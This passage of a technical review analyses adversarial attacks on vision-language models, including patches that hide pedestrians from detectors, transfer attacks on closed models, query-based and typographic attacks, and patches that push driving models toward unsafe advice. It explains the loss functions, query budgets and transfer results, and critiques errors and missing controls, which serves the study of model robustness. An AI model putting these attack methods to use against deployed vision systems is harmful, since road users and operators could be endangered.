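Those models date from 2023, but more recent work on reasoning supports the same conclusion. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), longer reasoning did little to protect a version of InternVL 3.5 from adversarial images. It helped significantly only after the researchers made the vision encoder more robust. The encoder also made a large difference in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026). With ordinary CLIP, noise of at most 4 steps cut the caption score on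 COCO photographs from 121.30 to 12.86. With FARE, a version of CLIP trained to resist such noise, the score fell from 108.69 to 67.22.

These experiments show that context can limit the damage from an attack and that reasoning alone helps little when the encoder's output is badly distorted. They do not show why detector patches fail, because most of them used noise made for the encoder under attack. A detector patch may distort the encoder's output too little for the language model to need to correct anything.

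### Patches made for the multimodal model itself

Liang and colleagues tested whether multimodal models resist patches made specifically for them, as they should if they are simply more robust than detectors. They tested eleven models: three closed-set detectors, three open-vocabulary detectors and five small multimodal models. For each model, they trained one patch with full access to the model's weights, using 1,324 photographs each showing exactly one person. The patch was a square centered on the person, with sides half the length of the shorter side of the person's bounding box. During training, they rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees and varied its brightness by up to 10%.

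They then tested each patch on the model it was trained against, with 331 more photographs and 999 street images from the Waymo driving dataset that were not used in training. They applied every patch digitally and never printed or photographed one, although the training included terms for printability.

A plain grey square in the same place served as the control, and Liang and colleagues judged boxes by the same overlap of at least half as in the shirt photographs. They let *G* be the set of images in which the model found the person despite the grey square, and calculated a conditional attack success rate:

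$$cASR = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} f_i$$

Here *f_i* is 1 if the model fails to find the person in image *i* with the adversarial patch, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model finds 80 of 100 people with the grey square, and the adversarial patch makes it miss 20 of those 80. The conditional rate is 25%. If the model also misses the other 20 people, the ordinary failure rate is 40%, but half of those misses are not due to the optimised pattern.

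On the 331 photographs, the conditional failure rates ranged from 9.2% to 57.7% for multimodal models and from 18.2% to 78.3% for detectors. InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B failed more often than two of the six detectors, and the detector YOLO-World failed less often than three of the five multimodal models. A carmaker that replaced YOLO-World with InternVL3-2B would make its system more vulnerable to this attack.

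The two groups' rates overlap, but the detectors' simple average is higher, at about 57% compared with 31% for the multimodal models. On the Waymo images, the averages are about 55% and 21%. However, the types of failure show that the attack suited some models better than others.

### Missing boxes and misplaced boxes

Liang and colleagues divided the failures into three types: omissions, where the model returns no valid box; substitutions, where its box lands on the patch; and displacements, where its box lands on neither the person nor the patch. The table gives each model's conditional rate in per cent and how much of it is due to each type. In each cell, the first figure is for the 331 photographs and the second is for the Waymo images.

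| Model | All failures | Omission | Substitution | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 78.3 / 86.1 | 72.8 / 81.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 5.5 / 4.6 |
| YOLO26s | 65.3 / 38.7 | 62.2 / 31.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.1 / 7.6 |
| RT-DETRv2 | 61.9 / 80.4 | 53.5 / 61.2 | 0.0 / 0.5 | 8.4 / 18.7 |
| YOLO-World | 18.2 / 25.3 | 15.6 / 22.4 | 0.7 / 0.3 | 1.8 / 2.6 |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | 63.6 / 62.1 | 49.4 / 8.8 | 3.4 / 16.6 | 10.8 / 36.7 |
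| Grounding DINO Base | 54.9 / 40.2 | 29.9 / 1.4 | 10.7 / 18.0 | 14.3 / 20.9 |
| InternVL3-2B | 57.7 / 35.4 | 56.7 / 4.6 | 0.0 / 1.3 | 1.0 / 29.5 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 55.2 / 15.4 | 53.4 / 8.9 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 1.9 / 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1 / 39.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.5 / 0.9 | 18.7 / 38.8 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 14.3 / 5.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 5.2 / 1.1 | 9.1 / 4.7 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 9.2 / 9.6 | 0.7 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 8.1 / 9.3 |

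InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B begin each box with a special token. If the patch makes that token unlikely enough, no box appears, so these models behave much like a detector with a threshold. The other three multimodal models write coordinates as ordinary text, with no special token to suppress, and they output coordinates whether or not they can locate the person. Against them, the patch can succeed only by moving the box far enough.

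This may be why the three models that write coordinates as text had the lowest failure rates among the multimodal models. Liang and colleagues tested only suppression, but their results at stricter overlap thresholds suggest that an attack designed to move these models' boxes might have done better. When they raised the required overlap from 0.5 to 0.9, Qwen3-VL-2B's failure rate rose from 20.1% to 95.6% without a single omission, whereas PaliGemma 2-3B's rose only from 55.2% to 68.6%. Output format is associated with the type of failure, but it can't be isolated as the cause because there are only five multimodal models and they also differ in training and design.

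The pattern of failures also changed on the Waymo images. InternVL3-2B's omissions fell from 56.7% to 4.6%, while its displacements rose from 1.0% to 29.5%. Both versions of Grounding DINO also shifted from omissions towards misplaced boxes, but the closed-set detectors still failed mainly by omission. InternVL3-2B's figures are the least certain. It found only 27.6% of people in the Waymo images when no patch was present, so its conditional rate is based on 305 images.

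Liang and colleagues consider misplaced boxes more dangerous than missing ones because downstream software receives a normal box with no sign of an error. A box on the patch is also smaller than the person, so software that estimates distance from size could place the pedestrian too far away. However, a missing box is an obvious error only if the software already has evidence that somebody is there. On an ordinary street, it could just as well mean that the road is clear.

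### The same patch with a different prompt

A detector patch is trained without any prompt, so nothing in its training makes it work across different questions. To isolate the effect of wording, Liang and colleagues kept each of their own patches fixed and rephrased the request for a bounding box. The table gives conditional success rates in per cent.

| Model | Prompt used in training | Three other wordings |
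|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 57.7 | 29.0, 45.9, 28.0 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 55.2 | 57.0, 43.4, 39.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1 | 17.2, 17.1, 17.9 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 14.3 | 1.6, 2.3, 1.3 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 9.2 | 19.7, 42.7, 30.1 |

Prompt wording affects whether a patch works. MiniCPM-V 4.6 looks like the most robust model with the original prompt, but its failure rate more than quadrupled when the request began with "Identify" instead of "Locate" and the format instructions changed slightly. For LFM2.5-VL-3B, every new wording made the patch nearly useless. These patches were made for multimodal models, so the test doesn't show how much prompt wording contributes to the failure of detector patches.

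Poor transfer is therefore not evidence of robustness. A carmaker that tested InternVL3-2B only with the adversarial shirts would not have learned that a patch trained on the model itself could hide more than half of the people the model still finds when a grey square is used instead.

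## How are patches made to work on a multimodal model the attacker cannot inspect?

The patch that hid people from InternVL3-2B depended on the model's weights, which anyone can download. GPT-4o's weights are not public, and a carmaker may keep its driving model's weights secret too. An attacker without the weights can optimise the patch on public encoders, test patches on the target model and adjust them based on its answers, or put up words or a sign the model can read.

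### Matching a picture of the goal

PhysPatch makes CLIP's vectors for the patched road scene resemble those for a picture of the goal, which Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o's drawing tool make from a description. The simplest loss for this is

$$L_{global} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - \cos(g_i^{adv}, g_i^{tar})\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of encoders, and *g* is the single vector an encoder uses to summarise a whole image, either the patched scene (*adv*) or the target picture (*tar*). A perfect match gives a loss of zero.

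AttackVLM relies on this kind of matching alone, and it reached only 1.7% on GPT-4o in Guo and colleagues' comparison. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines why such attacks fail. Their noise was spread almost uniformly over the image and had few recognisable details. Models often detected something odd in the image but not the target. After failed attacks with SSA-CWA, another older method, 21% of GPT-4o's descriptions and 75% of Gemini 2.0's were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract".

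M-Attack adds one step. In each round it crops a random part of the image, covering at least half of the area, enlarges the crop to full size and compares it with the target. The noise has to resemble the target in many partial views, so recognisable shapes build up in it. M-Attack also averages over three CLIP encoders. Two cut the image into small squares and contribute fine detail, while the third uses larger squares, 32 pixels wide, and contributes the overall structure.

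On 100 photographs, M-Attack succeeded against GPT-4o 95% of the time, Gemini 2.0 78% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29%, while AttackVLM never exceeded 2%. Using one surrogate encoder instead of three cut success by about 40%. When Li and colleagues matched whole images instead of crops, they got the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on the targets. An attacker who tracks only the surrogate's score can therefore make a patch less effective against the target by optimising it further.

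Li and colleagues reached 95% by altering the whole image and counting a similarity of 0.3 or more as a success. By a stricter measure, only 13% of GPT-4o's descriptions contained every keyword the researchers had assigned to the target. The 29.4% in Guo and colleagues' comparison is for a patch covering about 1% of a driving frame, with a success threshold of 0.5, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

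### Matching the parts as well

One vector per image leaves out a lot of detail. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, therefore kept the global loss and added a comparison of visual tokens. Because many tokens in an image are nearly identical, their method, FOA-Attack, groups each image's tokens into three clusters, or five if the attack fails, and uses the cluster centres. It then pairs the two images' centres by optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods from several sources to several destinations at the lowest cost.

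Suppose the road scene has one cluster for asphalt and one for a red panel, and the target picture has one for a sign face and one for sky. The cost of pairing two clusters is one minus their cosine similarity:

| | Sign face | Sky |
|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Red panel | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Pairing the panel with the sign face and the asphalt with the sky gives the smallest total difference, 0.7 instead of 1.7. The attack then changes the image to reduce these differences further. Making the panel more like a sign helps the attacker, but the attack also makes the road more like sky, which doesn't help, because the method has to pair every cluster with something.

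PhysPatch replaces the clusters with a singular value decomposition. Guo and colleagues put the tokens into a matrix *X*, one token per column, and write it as

$$X = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of *U* are directions in the encoder's feature space. The singular values in *Σ* measure how strongly each direction is present in the image, and *V* records which tokens contain it. A truncated decomposition keeps only the *k* strongest directions.

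Imagine an encoder that describes each square of an image with two numbers, one for "red sign" and one for "foliage". An image with five squares might give

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 & 3 & 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values are 6 for the sign direction and 1 for foliage. Setting *k* = 1 keeps the top row and changes the 1 in the bottom row to 0. The result is the rank-one matrix closest to *X*, and it retains 36/37, or about 97%, of the squared size of *X*. A real encoder such as ViT-B/16 turns a small image into 196 tokens of 768 numbers each, and Guo and colleagues keep ten directions.

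Their local loss is also one minus a cosine, between the truncated products *UΣ* of the two images, and they add it to the global loss with equal weight. The product leaves out *V*, so it contains no information about where things are. In the example, *UΣ* is (6, 0) whichever four squares contain the sign. This suits a patch attack because the sign can be in the middle of the target picture while the patch is at the side of the road.

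However, the loss can depend on an arbitrary choice of sign. Flipping the signs of a column of *U* and the matching column of *V* leaves *X* unchanged, so (−6, 0) is as valid as (6, 0). Two nearly identical images could therefore get a cosine of 1 or −1, depending on which sign the software returns. The published formulas include no step to prevent this.

### Does the decomposition make patches transfer?

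Guo and colleagues give a theoretical reason why the decomposition should help with unknown models. They argue that *UΣ* is largely the same for different encoders, and their proof assumes that the tokens *X′* of a second encoder are related to those of the first by

$$X' \approx QXPD + E$$

*Q* is a rotation or reflection of the feature space, *P* selects some of the tokens, *D* rescales them, and *E* is a small error.

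Separately trained encoders are not necessarily related by a rotation. Two of the surrogates, ViT-B/16 and ViT-g/14, use tokens of 768 and 1,408 numbers respectively, so no rotation can turn one's tokens into the other's.

The conclusion does not follow even if the assumption holds. According to the proof, the leading directions stay the same when *E* is zero. But if *Q* and *P* are left out of the example above and *D* multiplies the matrix's last token by 10, the singular values become 10 for the foliage and 6 for the sign, so the decomposition with *k* = 1 keeps the foliage and drops the sign.

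For errors that are not zero, the proof offers the inequality

$$\|X'\|_2 \le \|X\|_2 + \|E\|_2$$

This limits how large the strongest singular value can become, but not how far the directions can turn, which also depends on the gap between the singular values the method keeps and those it drops.

A pure rotation is the only change that does little harm, but it gives the decomposition no advantage. If *Q* rotates the tokens of both images in the same way, the cosine between the raw tokens does not change, so a loss without the decomposition would work just as well. The loss may still be useful in practice, but the evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

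### Crops that contain the patch

Random crops can miss a patch entirely, which cannot happen with noise that covers the whole image. When a crop misses the patch, the gradient for the patch's pixels is zero because nothing in the crop depends on them, so that round of optimization leaves the patch unchanged.

How often a crop misses the patch depends on the patch's position. In a frame of 1600 by 900 pixels, every crop with half the area and the same proportions (about 1131 by 636 pixels) includes a patch in the middle of the frame. But about 66% of these crops completely miss a patch 120 pixels wide whose centre is halfway up the frame and 100 pixels from the right edge. Larger crops miss it less often, and a crop with 90% of the frame's area always includes at least part of it.

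PhysPatch picks only crops that contain the patch's centre, so a crop can cut off part of the patch but never all of it.

### Which step raised the success rate?

Guo and colleagues removed one component at a time. The table shows the resulting success rates, in per cent, alongside those for earlier methods. All the attacks used the same encoders, pixel budget and stop-sign target. MuMoDig, a 2025 transfer attack, had the highest rate on GPT-4o of the methods older than M-Attack.

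| Method | Llama-3.2-90B | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuMoDig | 3.6 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| M-Attack | 30.7 | 29.4 | 10.0 |
| FOA-Attack | 33.1 | 34.3 | 13.4 |
| PhysPatch without guided crops | 34.6 | 37.5 | 13.6 |
| PhysPatch without the decomposition | 35.2 | 38.8 | 14.0 |
| PhysPatch in full | 37.2 | 40.3 | 14.5 |

On GPT-4o, DAPatch reached 1.9% and PhysPatch reached 40.3%, a rise of 38.4 points. Most of that rise, 27.5 points, came with M-Attack. FOA-Attack added another 4.9 points and PhysPatch the last 6.0. Part of PhysPatch's gain comes from the way it shapes its mask, since it reached only 37.9% without that step.

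The decomposition adds 1.5 points on GPT-4o, or about 15 of the 992 frames. When Guo and colleagues repeated the full attack three times on 100 frames, the rate on GPT-4o had a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The rate would vary less over all 992 frames, but a 1.5-point gain is still too small to show whether the decomposition helps. Removing it did lower the rate on all four models they tested, by 0.5 to 2.0 points. Guided crops added 2.8 points on GPT-4o, which suggests that wasted rounds were a minor problem at the positions they used.

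PhysPatch can also produce false reports of signs other than stop signs. On 100 frames, it made GPT-4o report a false speed limit sign in 35% and a false pedestrian crossing sign in 42%, compared with 30% and 35% for FOA-Attack. However, it needs a new patch for each frame, and each patch took about two and a half minutes to make.

### Results on models released in 2026

The models in that comparison all have successors. The closest available test of newer models is in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which extends FOA-Attack into a method called IAU-FOA. It tests the method on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs, with a budget of 16 steps and a success threshold of 0.5. The table gives success rates in per cent. MPCAttack is a rival method, and a dash means not tested.

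| Model | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.9 | 29.6 | 39.0 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.5 | 35.0 | 45.3 | 69.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.5 | 47.4 | 62.1 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.5 | 58.1 | 72.4 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.9 | 34.0 | 67.3 | 77.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | – | – | 31.5 | 61.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 71.3 | 81.2 |

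Newer models are still vulnerable to attacks made this way. Claude was the hardest target for M-Attack in early 2025, but in this study the Claude models were easier to fool than the GPT models with every method in the table. The two studies used different thresholds and surrogates, so we can't tell from them whether Claude became more vulnerable.

Two changes account for much of IAU-FOA's lead over FOA-Attack. First, it optimises the noise on copies of the image with different brightness and colour balance. Without these copies, its average rate on six commercial models fell from 85.5% to 67.5% in a test on 100 pairs. Second, it uses a looser form of optimal transport, which gives less influence to a cluster with no good counterpart (the asphalt in the example above). Returning to the strict form lowered the rate by 4.3 points, and removing token matching altogether lowered it by 16.3.

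Jia and colleagues also changed how they weight the encoders. FOA-Attack gives less weight to an encoder whose loss is falling quickly. IAU-FOA does nearly the opposite, giving more weight to an encoder whose similarity score is rising quickly. Equal weights reached 80.0%, random weights 81.7% and the new rule 85.5%, so most of the gain seems to come from the rule rather than from merely varying the weights.

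The table shows that attacks built with public encoders still transfer to closed models released in 2026. However, these attacks added noise to the whole image, and the models were describing photographs rather than choosing driving actions. A patch on 1% of the frame gives the attacker far fewer pixels to change, and the success rate for a roadside patch on the same models could be much lower.

### Using the target's answers as feedback

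An attacker who can query the target doesn't need a surrogate. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, used natural evolution strategies, which estimate a gradient from the model's outputs alone. They put a patch *θ* into a simulated scene, asked Dolphins what the car should do, and measured how far the meaning of the answer was from the advice they wanted. This distance is the loss *J*. They then tried small random changes to the patch:

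$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[J(\theta+\sigma\epsilon_i)-J(\theta-\sigma\epsilon_i)\right]\epsilon_i$$

Each *ε* is a random pattern the size of the patch, *σ* sets its strength, and *N* is the number of patterns per round. Suppose one pattern brightens pixel A and darkens pixel B. Adding it to the patch gives a loss of 0.58, and subtracting it gives 0.62. The lower loss is better, so this pattern shifts the next patch towards a brighter A and a darker B. The formula averages these shifts over all the patterns. If the model gives the same answer to both versions of the patch, the difference is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that pattern.

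The search covers very little of the space of possible patches. The smaller of the two patches has 512 by 512 pixels in three colours, so the attacker has to choose 786,432 numbers. The optimisation tries 20 patterns in each of 150 rounds, which means it explores 3,000 directions, or 0.4% of the 786,432. It can only succeed if a great many different patches would work.

The usual count of 6,000 queries per patch may also be too low. Fernandez and colleagues averaged the loss over five randomly shifted and brightened copies of each candidate. If every copy was a separate query, the total is 30,000.

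Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, tried to make the attack more efficient by first finding where a change to the image most affects the model's answer. Their method, HardPatch, divides the image into 49 squares, blanks out one at a time and checks how much the answer changes. It fills the most sensitive square with noise and tests 200 small random changes to it. It then updates the square using the average of the changes that brought the answer closer to the goal, and repeats this process up to 100 times. If the attack still fails, it moves on to the next square, trying at most four squares.

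HardPatch uses less of the feedback than natural evolution strategies do, because it records only whether a change helped, not by how much. Ai and colleagues present it as the first attack on such models that needs only inputs and outputs, but the method Fernandez and colleagues used also needs only those.

They report a success rate of 81% with 150 queries, and another table gives a range of 100 to 300 queries. Neither figure is easy to reconcile with their settings. Blanking out the squares takes 49 queries and a single round of changes takes 200, for a total of 249. Four squares with 100 rounds each would take about 80,000. The last column below shows how long each attack would take on Dolphins if queries were sent one at a time, at its measured speed of 1.34 seconds per answer.

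| Attack | Queries to the target | Time on Dolphins |
|---|---|---|
| PhysPatch | None to optimise the content | – |
| Natural evolution strategies, as reported | 6,000 | 2.2 hours |
| The same, if each copy is a query | 30,000 | 11 hours |
| HardPatch, as reported | 150 | 3 minutes |
| HardPatch, one round on one square | 249 | 6 minutes |
| HardPatch, all rounds on four squares | About 80,000 | 30 hours |

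Even a 30-hour attack would be practical for someone with their own copy of the model. A commercial service could notice or limit that many similar requests, so it is important to know whether the attack needs closer to 150 requests or 80,000.

The evidence that HardPatch works is stronger than the evidence that it is efficient. Ai and colleagues tried to make models answer "Unknown" and scored each answer by its similarity to that word. On BLIP-2, blanking out the chosen squares gave an average score of 0.463, and adding the optimised noise raised it to 0.841, so covering part of the picture doesn't explain the full effect. Choosing the squares at random instead of searching for sensitive ones lowered the score for one task from 0.862 to 0.714, so the search helped too.

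The results are weaker evidence about newer models and about driving. The main targets were BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, all from 2023. On GPT-4V and Claude 3.5 the average scores were 0.759 and 0.772, below the 0.8 that Ai and colleagues require for a success. All tests used image files, and none of the images showed a driving task. The method places four squares, which together cover about 8% of the picture, wherever the model is most sensitive, and on a street that could be the sky or a pedestrian's face.

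### Words and signs

An attacker can also avoid the problem of transfer by using readable text. A pattern optimised on CLIP may not work on another encoder, but any model that can read will recognise the word "stop". In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), OpenAI researchers stuck a paper label with the word "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. They called this a typographic attack.

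*Towards Transferable Attacks Against Vision-LLMs in Autonomous Driving with Typography* (2024) applied the idea to traffic scenes. The method generates false answers to questions about a scene and adds them to the image as text. *CHAI* (2025) also optimises the wording, searching for instructions that a model will follow when they appear on a sign in front of the camera. Its tests covered driving, drones and a real robotic vehicle, and it outperformed earlier attacks. Because the attack optimises the sign's language, it depends less on how a particular encoder represents pixels.

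Guo and colleagues observed that patches made by matching features contain partial features of the target object, whereas those from older methods look more like random noise. PhysPatch may therefore work partly because its patch resembles a faint stop sign. A simple control would blend the target picture itself into the same region, with the same pixel budget and no optimisation, much as Brown and colleagues pasted in a photograph of a real toaster. Guo and colleagues report no such control, so it is unclear how much of the 40.3% depends on the optimised pattern.

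If a poster shows a stop sign and the model reports a stop sign, it has described the image correctly. The error is treating the poster as an instruction to traffic, and to detect that, testers have to ask the model about the car's next action.

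## Does one patch work on several driving models?

Cars from different makers may run different models but pass the same roadside poster. If each model needed its own patch, an attacker who didn't know which model a car runs would have to guess which patch to use. PhysPatch doesn't show whether one patch works on several driving models, because Guo and colleagues tested only general models and made a new patch for every frame. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability*, Fernandez and colleagues tested the same patches on three driving models.

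### Three models and nine pairings

The tests used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with a single forward camera. In the crosswalk scene, a car approaches at 30 km/h while a pedestrian crosses, and the patch fills an advertising panel on a bus shelter. The attacker wants the model to advise the car to accelerate or keep its speed. In the highway scene, the car travels at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier, the patch is on a billboard, and the attacker wants the model to advise turning right, towards the barrier.

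Fernandez and colleagues used natural evolution strategies to optimise a patch for each model in each scene, then tested every patch on all three models. Each pairing of patch and model had five approaches per scene, with 8 to 12 frames from each approach, so each success rate is based on roughly 40 to 60 frames. The table gives the rates for the crosswalk in per cent.

| Patch made for | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
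|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| OmniDrive | 61.7 | 84.4 | 68.5 |
| LeapVAD | 65.2 | 72.1 | 71.7 |

To summarise the table, they define a transfer rate:

$$T_{ij} = \frac{ASR_{ij}}{ASR_{ii}}$$

Here *i* is the model the patch was made for and *j* is the model under attack. The LeapVAD patch succeeded in 71.7% of frames on LeapVAD and 65.2% on Dolphins, so its transfer rate to Dolphins is 65.2 / 71.7 = 0.91. The lowest rate at the crosswalk is 0.73, for the OmniDrive patch on Dolphins. Fernandez and colleagues report a mean transfer rate of 0.815 for the crosswalk and 0.833 for the highway, and conclude that having a variety of models on the road offers little protection by itself.

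Each scene's results contain one arithmetic error. At the crosswalk, the LeapVAD patch did slightly better on OmniDrive than on LeapVAD itself, so the transfer rate should be 72.1 / 71.7 = 1.01. The published rate is 0.85, which comes from dividing by OmniDrive's 84.4 instead. On the highway, the same error gives 0.87 instead of 1.01. With both errors corrected, the mean transfer rate is 0.84 at the crosswalk and 0.85 on the highway.

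The correction barely changes the means, but it reverses a ranking of the models by vulnerability. Fernandez and colleagues score each model by averaging the transfer rates of the two patches made for the other models. At the crosswalk, Dolphins scores 0.820, LeapVAD 0.814 and OmniDrive 0.810, so they call Dolphins the most exposed and OmniDrive partly isolated. After the correction, OmniDrive scores 0.89, the highest of the three.

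Neither ranking is very reliable. Even if 50 frames were independent, a 65% success rate would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way, and frames from the same approach are far from independent.

The ratio can also mislead because a patch that rarely works can still have a high one. A patch that succeeds in 2% of frames on its own model and 1.8% on another has a transfer rate of 0.90. Success rates in this study are much higher, but the ratio still distorts comparisons between patches. On average, the OmniDrive patch fooled the other two models in 65.1% of frames, while the Dolphins patch did so in 60.2%. Yet the OmniDrive patch has the lower mean transfer rate, 0.77 against 0.79, because it worked better on its own model than the Dolphins patch did on Dolphins. Judged by success rates, the three models were about equally vulnerable to patches made for the others, which fooled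 Dolphins in 63.5% of frames, OmniDrive in 65.2% and LeapVAD in 65.3%.

### A patch made for all three models

Fernandez and colleagues also made a universal patch, optimised on all three models together. It succeeded on 64.3% of frames with Dolphins, 69.8% with OmniDrive and 63.5% with LeapVAD. They do not describe how they combined the three models during optimisation.

Optimising the crosswalk patch on several models showed no benefit in this test. The patch made for LeapVAD alone did better on every model, with 65.2%, 72.1% and 71.7%, though the differences on Dolphins and OmniDrive are small enough to be chance. This is surprising, since M-Attack did much better with three surrogate encoders than with one. One possible reason is that a search with so few queries finds only coarse patterns, which work on all three models anyway.

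### The same group's earlier figures

In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack*, Fernandez and colleagues tested the same three models in the same two scenes, with the same patch sizes and search settings. The success rates differ more than one would expect.

| Model | Crosswalk, comparative study | Crosswalk, transfer study | Highway, comparative study | Highway, transfer study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
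| Dolphins | 73.1 | 76.0 | 79.2 | 78.3 |
| OmniDrive | 71.8 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 85.7 |
| LeapVAD | 68.4 | 71.7 | 81.7 | 73.9 |

OmniDrive's rate at the crosswalk is 12.6 points higher in the transfer study than in the comparative study. On the highway, LeapVAD is the easiest model to fool in the comparative study but the hardest in the transfer study. The comparative study's margins of error, about 3 points for each rate, are too small to explain these differences.

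Its description of the search mentions querying only Dolphins, so the patches shown to OmniDrive and LeapVAD may have been transferred from Dolphins. That wouldn't reconcile the two papers either, because in the transfer study the Dolphins patch reached only 58.3% on OmniDrive at the crosswalk, 13.5 points below the earlier figure.

The transfer rates also depend on which figure is used for the success of OmniDrive's own patch. If that figure were 71.8% of frames instead of 84.4%, the lowest transfer rate at the crosswalk would be 0.86 instead of 0.73.

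### What would an ordinary poster have done?

Both studies compare patched scenes with scenes that have no patch. In the comparative study, the models gave the unsafe advice in only 3.8% to 6.3% of frames without a patch, so something about the patches clearly mattered. But neither study included a comparison with a plain or random poster in the same place.

This gap matters more for transfer than for an attack on a single model. If any bright, unfamiliar poster distracted all three models, every patch would seem to transfer to every model, and the table would look much as it does. To remove this effect, one could subtract the success rate *C* of a control patch on each model:

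$$T'_{ij} = \frac{ASR_{ij} - C_j}{ASR_{ii} - C_i}$$

Nobody has measured *C* in these scenes. The table shows how two of the crosswalk transfer rates would change if *C* had the same value for every model.

| Assumed success of a control patch | LeapVAD patch on Dolphins | OmniDrive patch on Dolphins |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 40% | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| 60% | 0.44 | 0.07 |

If a control patch had no more effect than an empty panel, the published rates would need no correction. But if the control patch fooled the models in 60% of frames, the OmniDrive patch would hardly transfer to Dolphins at all.

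*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) tested patches on four driving planners and found that control patches can score surprisingly high. These planners are not language models; they rate a fixed list of possible paths and choose the best one. The researchers optimised one patch for each planner and pasted it onto nearby vehicles in recorded driving scenes, then did the same with a random texture as the control. All figures are percentages.

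| Planner | Attack success, random patch | Attack success, optimised patch | Collisions, no patch | Collisions, random patch | Collisions, optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 44.8 | 68.7 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 13.6 |
| GTRS-DP | 55.2 | 61.2 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 10.7 |
| GTRS-Aug | 47.8 | 50.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 9.1 |
| GTRS-Dense | 41.8 | 52.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.9 |

The random patch's success rate was between 65% and 94% of the optimised patch's, about the same range as the transfer rates in the driving-model study. A patch's high success rate on a model it wasn't made for may therefore depend little on its optimised pattern. Collisions, however, hardly changed with the random patch.

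On the highway, Fernandez and colleagues counted only advice to turn right, which an ordinary billboard seems unlikely to prompt in most frames. Distraction is a more plausible explanation at the crosswalk, because a model that overlooks the pedestrian will advise driving on.

The patch's small size in the camera image is another reason to want a control. At 10 metres from the crosswalk, the patch takes up 5% to 7% of the frame's width, or 96 to 134 of 1,920 pixels. Dolphins processes images of 336 by 336 pixels. If the whole frame is squeezed into that square, the patch shrinks to about 17 to 24 pixels across and 30 to 42 high, the area of three to five of the 576 visual tokens. At that size, a pattern of 512 by 512 pixels loses most of its detail and keeps mainly its broad areas of colour and brightness. A control with the same average colours but a scrambled pattern would show whether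 the patch's effect depends on more than those average colours.

### Is a shared vision encoder responsible?

Fernandez and colleagues attribute most of each model's weakness to its vision encoder (79.2% for Dolphins, 81.5% for OmniDrive and 76.8% for LeapVAD). They don't explain how they calculated these shares, which are hard to define. Everything a patch does to the language model passes through the encoder, so in one sense the encoder's share is always 100%. A clearer experiment would keep the language model fixed and change the encoder, or the other way round.

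As further evidence, they report stronger transfer between Dolphins and LeapVAD, which they group together as models with CLIP-based encoders, than with OmniDrive, which they set apart because it uses EVA-CLIP. The corrected figures show the opposite. The table averages the transfer rates in both directions for each pair of models.

| Pair | Crosswalk, as published | Crosswalk, corrected | Highway, corrected |
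|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins and LeapVAD | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| OmniDrive and LeapVAD | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Dolphins and OmniDrive | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Once the slip is fixed, patches transfer best between OmniDrive and LeapVAD, which the study places in different groups. The grouping is also doubtful because EVA-CLIP is a version of CLIP, and the study itself lists LeapVAD's encoder as Qwen-VL-7B, which is an entire vision-language model.

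With only three models, and so three pairs, even a clear pattern would be weak evidence that a shared encoder makes patches transfer. The models in each pair also differ in language model, training data and how they connect vision to language, and any of these differences could give one pair a higher transfer rate than the other two. A shared encoder is still a plausible cause, since attacks built on public CLIP models work on many other systems, but this study doesn't establish it.

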